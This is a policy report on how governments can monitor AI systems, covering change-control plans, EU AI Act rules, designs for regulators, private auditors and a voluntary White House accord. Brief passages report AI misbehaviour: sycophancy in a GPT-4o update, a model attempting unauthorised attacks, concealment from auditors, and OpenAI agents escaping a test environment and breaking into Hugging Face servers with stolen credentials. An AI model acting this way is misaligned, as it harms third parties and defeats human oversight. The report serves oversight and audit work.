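According to Osborne Clarke's account of the amended AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to give European market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and their training and testing data. Authorities will also be able to demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The AI Office can order companies to keep relevant "data and documents" for the systems it supervises. This might cover old versions of a model, but the provision does not mention them.

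### Change control plans for medical devices

Approving every change separately would be slow, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices ask for approval in advance. Congress authorised such *predetermined change control plans* in 2022. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe:

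- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- how they could affect the device's safety and effectiveness

The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for changes together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give general permission to let a system learn by itself, replace the model freely or sell the device for a new purpose.

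One example is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease. The first version used only CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer, IMVARIA, added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity under its plan. The plan required the new version to meet the original device's targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it. IMVARIA also had to show that neither rate had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

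The team, which includes IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed easily, although the intervals show that the improvement could be due to chance. The 10-point margin is fairly generous for a tool that detects only 41% of cases, since a slightly worse version could also have passed. If a company compared each new version only with the last, small losses could build up over several updates. Fixed targets limit the total loss, though the 30% target is well below what the first version achieved.

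Registries and clinical trials collected the 300 patients' records between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair. But this test can't show whether Fibresolve still works as well on today's patients and scanners, so the developer also needs continuous checks.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found one for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Two other counts put the share higher, though still low. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or one in six, and the consultancy Innolitics found them for 30 of 295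 from 2025, or about one in ten. Those two counts add up to more than 43, so the three cannot all measure the same thing.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and think that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. Many companies may not know early enough what they will want to change. Also, only 72% of the plans had public details on all four elements that the researchers looked for: the changes, the testing method, the effect on safety and how the manufacturer would notify users.

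On 30 September 2025, the FDA also asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI medical devices perform in real-world use, including ways to detect drift through changes in inputs and outputs. Comments were due by 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request created no new duties for manufacturers.

### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

The AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change that the developer described in advance, in the original assessment and the technical documentation, does not need a new assessment.

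*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not say how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A developer might write "we will retrain the model on new data" and argue that this covers almost any change. The FDA asks developers to describe their tests as well as the changes, which would be a sensible model for Europe.

The developer also has to know whether a change affects compliance before it knows whether it needs a new assessment. As with incident reporting, this gives companies some incentive to test less. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring a standard set of tests after every update.

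The rule also doesn't cover drift, because nobody has modified the system.

### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can judge whether the systems still comply. Where relevant, they must also study how a system interacts with other AI systems. Each developer needs a written monitoring plan. Companies that already have a plan under other product laws, such as those for medical devices, can add the new elements to it.

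The original law told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments weakened this to guidance that includes a template, and gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish it, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Like the incident-reporting rules in Article 73, Article 72 already formally applies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, but it probably requires nothing yet.

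The article does not set a sample size, an alarm level or a timetable for testing. A developer could perhaps argue that a yearly review of complaints is enough for a low-risk use. The developer also depends on data that deployers "may" provide, and police forces can withhold sensitive operational data. The Commission's guidance would be much more useful if the template had fields for the baseline, the measure, the alarm level, the sampling method and what the developer will do after an alarm. An inspector could then compare the plan with the logs.

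### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | Cost | Speed | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval of every change | High, because officials review each one | Often months per change | Drift, and harm from the old version while a repair waits for approval |
| Approval in advance | One longer review, then the developer's own tests | Fast for planned changes | Drift, and problems that the agreed tests don't measure |
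| Continuous checks | Continuing staff time to sample and judge cases | No delay to changes, but detection takes time | Harm before the alarm, rare failures and unrecorded outcomes |

Innolitics calculated that the median AI device cleared by the FDA in 2025 took 142 days to complete the process. At that pace, approving five updates in a row would take almost two years, but GPT-4o had five major updates in about one year. Re-approval therefore suits products that rarely change. It also suits changes that give a system a new purpose.

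Approving changes in advance is much faster, but it depends on choosing the right tests. OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, so a change control plan built on the same tests would have allowed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Continuous checks can detect problems that nobody planned for, but some people are harmed first. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week. If its failure rate doubles to 4%, it gives 200 extra wrong answers each week. An office that checks 100 answers a week would, on average, detect the increase after about four weeks and 760 extra wrong answers. If it checked 500 a week, it would on average detect the increase in less than a week, after about 150 extra wrong answers. The office can decide how many answers to check by comparing the cost of extra reviewers with the harm to people who wrongly go without benefits.

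## Which public body should do the monitoring

A benefits office can check its own chatbot's answers, but it usually cannot test the underlying model. It also cannot tell whether a bank or hospital using the same model has the same problem, so some public body needs to monitor AI systems across organizations. Governments can create a single AI regulator, rely on the regulators that already supervise each industry, add a central unit to support those regulators, or fund a technical institute that tests models but has no enforcement powers.

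| Design | Expertise | Coverage | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI regulator | Strong on AI, weaker on medicine or lending | Wide, if the law is broad | Can be strong, but companies have only one body to win over | Slow to create | High |
| Existing sector regulators | Strong on the sector, often weak on AI | Gaps between sectors | Varies by regulator | Can start now | Low at first, but each needs its own AI specialists |
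| Sector regulators with a central unit | Strong on both, if they share what they know | Wide, if every regulator takes part | Harder to capture than one body | Quick to start, slower to agree | Medium |
| Technical institute without enforcement powers | Strong on the models themselves | Only companies that cooperate | Weak if it depends on ministers for money and companies for access | Quick | Fairly low |

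### One AI regulator

The best-known proposal for a single regulator is *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017), which called for a US agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms, developers would have to show that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use and had safeguards against misuse. For example, the agency might require a self-driving car to be as safe per mile as a typical car from 2012, or approve its software only for motorways.

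Tutt's main argument for a single agency is that the same algorithm can end up in many products. If it steers both a car and a drone, separate regulators might hold it to different standards, and neither would learn from the other's mistakes. One agency could also attract more of the best specialists than ten agencies competing for them. The first argument is stronger now than in 2017, when Tutt had to imagine one algorithm that could drive a car and fly an aeroplane. Today the same language model may rank job applicants, summarise medical records and answer questions about benefits.

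Tutt also worried about regulators' motivation, drawing on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's work on consumer credit. They argued that US bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but cared more about the banks' profits, while the Federal Trade Commission had the motivation but not the authority. Congress later created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had both. Like the bank regulators, a car or aviation regulator may have other priorities and treat AI as a minor part of its job.

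The typical failure of a single regulator is *capture*, in which it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Tutt accepted this risk because he thought the alternative was more likely to be "incoherence and inaction". The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, warns that FDA-style oversight could also turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing laws. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects to requiring approval at all.

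The FDA judges a drug against the condition it is supposed to treat, but a general-purpose language model has no single intended use, so the standard "safe and effective for its intended use" doesn't mean much for one. A regulator could approve each use separately instead, but there are a great many uses to review.

Creating a new agency also takes time. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the British Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that trend continued and a new regulator took two years to set up, the models could complete tasks about 28 times as long by the time it opened.

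### Existing sector regulators

Sector regulators know how people use a product. In Britain, one agency approves medical devices and another inspects hospitals. Both already deal with the makers of diagnostic tools, so the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks they are better placed than central government to gather information about automated diagnosis. Sector regulators can also act without waiting for an AI law. In the Avride case, a recall followed less than four months after the US car safety regulator opened its investigation.

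British ministers have defended this approach. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether voluntary testing was enough, a minister replied that a series of regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. But the minister also mentioned new powers to bring "unregulated chatbots" under the law, which shows where this approach tends to fail. A chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice doesn't belong to any one sector, and neither does hiring software, since every industry hires people.

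Regulators can also duplicate each other's work. A bank regulator and a hospital inspector might ask the same developer for the same test results in different formats, and neither would see that the developer's model was failing in both banks and hospitals. Each would need its own AI specialists, and regulators don't always judge accurately what resources new work will require. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a study of *sandboxes*, schemes in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need.

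### Sector regulators with a central unit

A central unit would avoid some of the duplication while leaving decisions about each sector to the regulators who understand it. In the version the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2023, regulators would tell the unit about problems with products in their sectors. The unit would check whether the same underlying model was responsible, send the developer one request for information and share the answer with all the regulators. If a benefits chatbot and a bank's chatbot both started giving wrong answers in the same week, the unit could ask the developer whether it had just updated the model.

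This design may also be harder to capture. Tutt, although in favour of a central agency, quoted the argument that two agencies that share responsibility are harder to capture than one. When this design fails, it is usually because nobody takes charge. The unit learns only what the regulators pass on, and a regulator may decide that AI is the unit's responsibility. The design can also be slow to set up. When the British government proposed central functions of this kind in March 2023, it expected to need more than a year to have a first version of them all in place.

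The European Union is running the largest trial of a similar arrangement. Its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The office now also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

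The EU's AI Office generally oversees a chatbot if the same company developed both the chatbot and the model it runs on. If a German company builds hiring software on another company's model, the German authorities oversee the software. If an update to the model then makes the software rank older applicants lower, the German authorities will probably need the AI Office's help to find out why.

Most EU countries were late in naming their national authorities. About a year after the August 2025 deadline, the Future of Privacy Forum listed only five countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point, and three more whose notifications still depended on final national decisions. Callahan (2026), in *EU’s AI Act ‘Teeth Pulled’ by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations*, reports that nine of the 27 countries had fully designated their authorities by June, but gives no source.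 These figures may measure different things, since a country can name an authority before it notifies the Commission, and the number has probably risen since.

Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the remaining countries have until December 2027 to name an authority. Staffing it will be harder, because all twenty-seven countries will be competing with each other, the AI Office and AI companies for the same few specialists.

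### A technical institute without enforcement powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest example of a scientific body that tests AI models but cannot fine the companies that make them. Companies have less to fear from showing such a body their unreleased models, and scientists may prefer research to writing enforcement notices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and bringing top specialists into government for less than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years.

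AISI also gets more attention from the head of government than most regulators do. At the end of November its directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a warning, which AISI published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

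But a body that relies on influence needs others to act on its advice. On the same day, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), though he could not order them to accept it. This design typically fails when a good report changes nothing, as when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had found that the model attempted unauthorised attacks.

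The Ada Lovelace Institute now wants Britain to go further than the Institute proposed in 2023. In July 2026 it said AISI had world-class technical capacity but was still disconnected from regulatory action, and called for a dedicated AI regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over access to models among ten gaps in British policy.

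A cheaper remedy would be to strengthen AISI's links with Britain's existing regulators. A minister told a committee of the UK Parliament that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. This is useful but depends on the right people talking to each other. A law could instead require AISI to send relevant findings to the responsible regulator, and require the regulator to explain what it did about them. AISI would then do much of the central unit's job. This would not help with problems that no regulator is responsible for, so part of the case for a new one would remain.

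### The American centre

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects President Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September.

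*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for about 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may want a credible tester, but it may also prefer a well-funded centre with no powers to a regulator.

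CAISI has no permanent leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

More recently, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. The new arrangement probably didn't cause the halt to publication, which seems to have come first.

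Others argue, reasonably, that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office in a large department is easy to ignore, and AISI's letter shows what direct access to a head of government can achieve. Trump has also formed a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice-president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), who could act on a warning that reached the group.

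But the White House has also asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, so it has a political interest in good news about them. AISI's letter was public, so anyone could compare what the scientists wrote with what the prime minister did. If CAISSI only reports privately, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are ignoring it.

### What independence requires

CAISI's director can lose the job within days, so in practice the body is not very independent, although the Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The usual protection is a fixed term and a rule that ministers can dismiss the head only for a stated reason, such as misconduct.

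In the United States, protection from dismissal is legally fragile. Tutt liked the design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director could act quickly and was protected from dismissal. A federal appeals court had just ruled that combination unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2020. Tutt's fallback was a commission with several members. But in March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without accusing them of misconduct, so commissioners may not be protected either.

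A body that has to ask ministers for money every year has an incentive not to embarrass them. A budget that covers several years would weaken that incentive. Fees from companies can also provide steady income, as they do for the FDA, but they make the regulator depend on the industry.

Gifts in kind create similar problems. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, not to supervise AI companies, so the conflict is limited. The conflict would be much more serious if AISI relied on such credits to test the same companies' models.

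**A duty to publish.** The public saw AISI's letter because the prime minister asked for it to be published. CAISSI was able to stop publishing without a public explanation. A law could require a testing body to publish its findings by a deadline, remove only details that are dangerous or commercially secret, and explain why it removed them.

Publication also helps with what Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expert agencies to deal with complex technology, but that expertise makes the agencies harder for courts, lawmakers and the public to understand and oversee. The law has traditionally responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons. According to Caputo, these procedures have accumulated to the point that they make government both less effective and harder to understand. A short public report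 on each test may therefore do more good than a long list of procedures.

A monitoring body that is independent of ministers should still answer to parliament. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI in July, and its request went unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI's own test had recently led models to act against real people, so the committee had good reason to ask questions.

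AISI has recruited well despite paying less than AI companies, perhaps because it offers early access to the most advanced models and a chance to do useful work. Keeping staff may be harder, since they gain knowledge that AI companies want and may hire them for.

Matt Clifford, who chairs the British public research funder ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, recently took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether some conflicts were too serious for Clifford to manage by withdrawing from particular decisions. ARIA funds research and does not test companies' models. Someone who tested models for a public body while working for an AI company would have a more serious conflict,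 because they would have seen competitors' unreleased models.

Governments could ban testers from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait before joining a company whose models they have tested. A long wait would put off good applicants, because most of the jobs for people with these skills are at the same few companies. Six months to a year seems a sensible compromise, because models change so quickly that much of what a tester knows will be out of date by then.

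### Whether to combine safety and fairness

When one body is responsible for both safety and fairness, safety can easily crowd out fairness. The body is unlikely to give a gap in interview rates between older and younger applicants as much attention as a warning that humans may lose control of AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

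Monitoring safety and monitoring fairness also require different people and data. Safety testing needs virologists and malware experts, and often has to be done in secret. Fairness investigations need statisticians, discrimination lawyers, and records of real decisions that include people's age, sex and ethnicity. Investigators also need to hear complaints from the people affected, such as rejected applicants, who may not think to take them to a secretive security institute.

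Equality bodies already do some of this monitoring. In 2018 Sweden's Equality Ombudsman looked into a state-owned bank's automated credit scoring of people over 60, and the bank changed its rules. Data-protection authorities can also help. Those in Britain and Norway run sandboxes for AI products, which let them see some systems before release. But these authorities also have to limit the use of sensitive data, and a bias test may need more of it, so their duties can conflict.

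The best argument for having one body monitor both safety and fairness is that equality bodies and ombudsmen often lack technical skill. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that existing ombudsmen have struggled to examine automated decisions. An equality body is also unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to show it an unreleased model. A combined body would negotiate access once, and the same engineers could check whether an update had made a model both better at hacking and worse at ranking older applicants.

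Politics can also influence a separate monitoring body. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission specialises in discrimination, but it closed its remaining disparate-impact cases when the administration's policy changed.

If public bodies shared engineers but made their decisions separately, they would avoid the worst of both problems. The AI Act partly does this. It required each member state to list the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, by November 2024, though some were late. Under the high-risk rules, these authorities will be able to obtain a system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

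Britain could give its equality regulator the right to order a set number of tests from AISI each year. The regulator would choose the questions and publish the results, and AISI could not drop the work when its priorities changed. The British government says organisations using AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", but it is hard to hold them accountable if nobody has the skills to find those outputs.

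## Private auditors under public supervision

Public bodies that test AI models have to compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. Governments could instead supervise private auditors who do most of the testing. The state would decide what outcomes developers must achieve and license the auditors, and developers would pay for the audits. Officials would recheck some of the auditors' work and withdraw the licences of those who did it badly. The United States supervises company accounts in much this way, with private firms auditing the accounts and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspecting the firms. Congress created the board in 2002, after the auditor of the energy company Enron had approved misleading accounts.

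### Audits, licences and regulatory markets

In an *ordinary third-party audit*, a developer hires an outside organisation and negotiates what it will examine and what it may publish. A law can require the audit without licensing the auditor, as New York City's does for hiring tools.

A *licensed verification organisation* needs the government's permission to operate. The government sets the required outcomes, and the organisation chooses the tests and certifies the developers that pass. Some American bills would rely on such organisations.

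In a *regulatory market*, licensed private regulators also write the detailed rules, and developers must hire one of them. Jack Clark, who later co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They hoped competition would lead private regulators to find better and cheaper methods than a government would.

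Suppose the required outcome is that a model does not help a beginner make a biological weapon. An ordinary audit might check only whether the company ran the tests it had promised. A verification organisation would decide for itself which tests were good enough. A private regulator could also order the company to remove dangerous material from its training data, while a competing regulator might allow the data but require stronger filters.

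Competition among private regulators works best when the government can measure the outcome. If robotaxis overseen by one regulator crash twice as often per mile as those overseen by another, officials can withdraw the first regulator's licence. But a strict regulator and a lax one might both go years without a catastrophe, and developers would then have good reason to choose whichever was cheaper. To tell the two apart, officials would have to examine their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

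### What an audit of a frontier developer examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The plan has no separate category for unfair treatment. It also leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models, so most hiring software would need a separate audit.

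The plan favours auditing the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still give the wrong impression. A developer may protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or it may secure its customers' accounts but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. Auditors would look at how the company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could point to a model they had not heard about. They would also interview staff to find out whether people follow the written policies.

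Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some filters off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
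| 2 | Months | Key systems with all safeguards off; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | All models, including weights and training data; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

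Level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when the plan appeared in January 2026. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

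Deep access could expose trade secrets, so auditors might work at the company's offices or on devices that it monitors. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. OpenMined's software is designed to protect both sides, and Anthropic and AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Under the plan, auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refused access without a good reason. Findings would lapse when the company made an important change to the system, which would help with the problem of updates after an audit.

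### The Gujarat trial

Companies usually hire their own auditors, and the best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while doing the work properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

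Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
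- They paid every auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. The results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys show how the auditors had been cheating:

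| Readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but in the rechecks 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

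Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator set penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was under one and a half times the limit.

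The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of the estimated effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

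The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might have found ways to corrupt the people doing the rechecks.

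### How far the trial applies to AI

A frontier developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire someone else next year, just as a Gujarati plant could. The new way of paying auditors would be fairly easy to copy. Developers would pay a levy to a public body, which would choose and pay the auditors. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, the levy on six developers would total $30 million. That is three times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, but little compared with what the leading developers spend on computing.

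Rechecking AI audits would be much harder than rechecking pollution readings. Pollution has a legal limit, and two teams that use the same method at the same chimney should get similar readings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors of frontier AI have no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. If a second team got dangerous instructions out of a model that the first team had called safe, the first team might have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. This uncertainty also makes it difficult to pay auditors for accuracy. A regulator could still recheck some things, such as whether the auditors ran the tests they reported and whether they tested the version that people use.

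In each year of the trial, Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants for them to audit. With six frontier developers, rechecking a random 20% of audits would mean rechecking about one a year, so a regulator would do better to recheck part of every audit. Auditors would also depend heavily on each client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is a common warning sign. An auditor that divided its work equally among six frontier developers and had no other clients would get about 17% of its fees from each.

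Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. They suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would at a large AI developer. The trial is strong evidence that auditors may write false reports when the client chooses them and nobody checks, but weaker evidence about which remedy would work for AI. Honest reports may also change little if nobody acts on them, since the plants that cut their pollution were those with the most to fear from the regulator.

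### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator delegates too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work, so it doesn't have to hire thousands more engineers. The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. During development, Boeing extended the software to work at lower speeds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, manuals for US airlines did not mention the software. Two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people.

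Brundage and colleagues treat the case as a warning about self-certification and too much deference to companies. Congress responded to it in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who do its work, and by forbidding manufacturers to put undue pressure on them. Outside auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but they can also be deceived, and a regulator that relies on their reports may not notice. A government that supervises AI auditors would need some specialists of its own who could question an audit and repeat parts of it.

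### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

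The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies later agreed on some with the government's Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

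The pledges are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and receiving the report in 2029. The auditor would also start up to a month before the standards were due, and the standards would be the company's own. None of the dated commitments requires the company to publish the audit.

The accord is in some ways weaker than the old system in Gujarat, where auditors needed certificates and sent their reports to a regulator that could close a plant. Still, it commits six of the largest AI companies to outside audits, which most of them had no legal duty to commission. In January, journalists and members of Congress can also ask who each company's auditor is and what it has been hired to examine.

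### What employees may tell an auditor

An auditor also needs the audited company's employees to feel free to answer questions. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 9 October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

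OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

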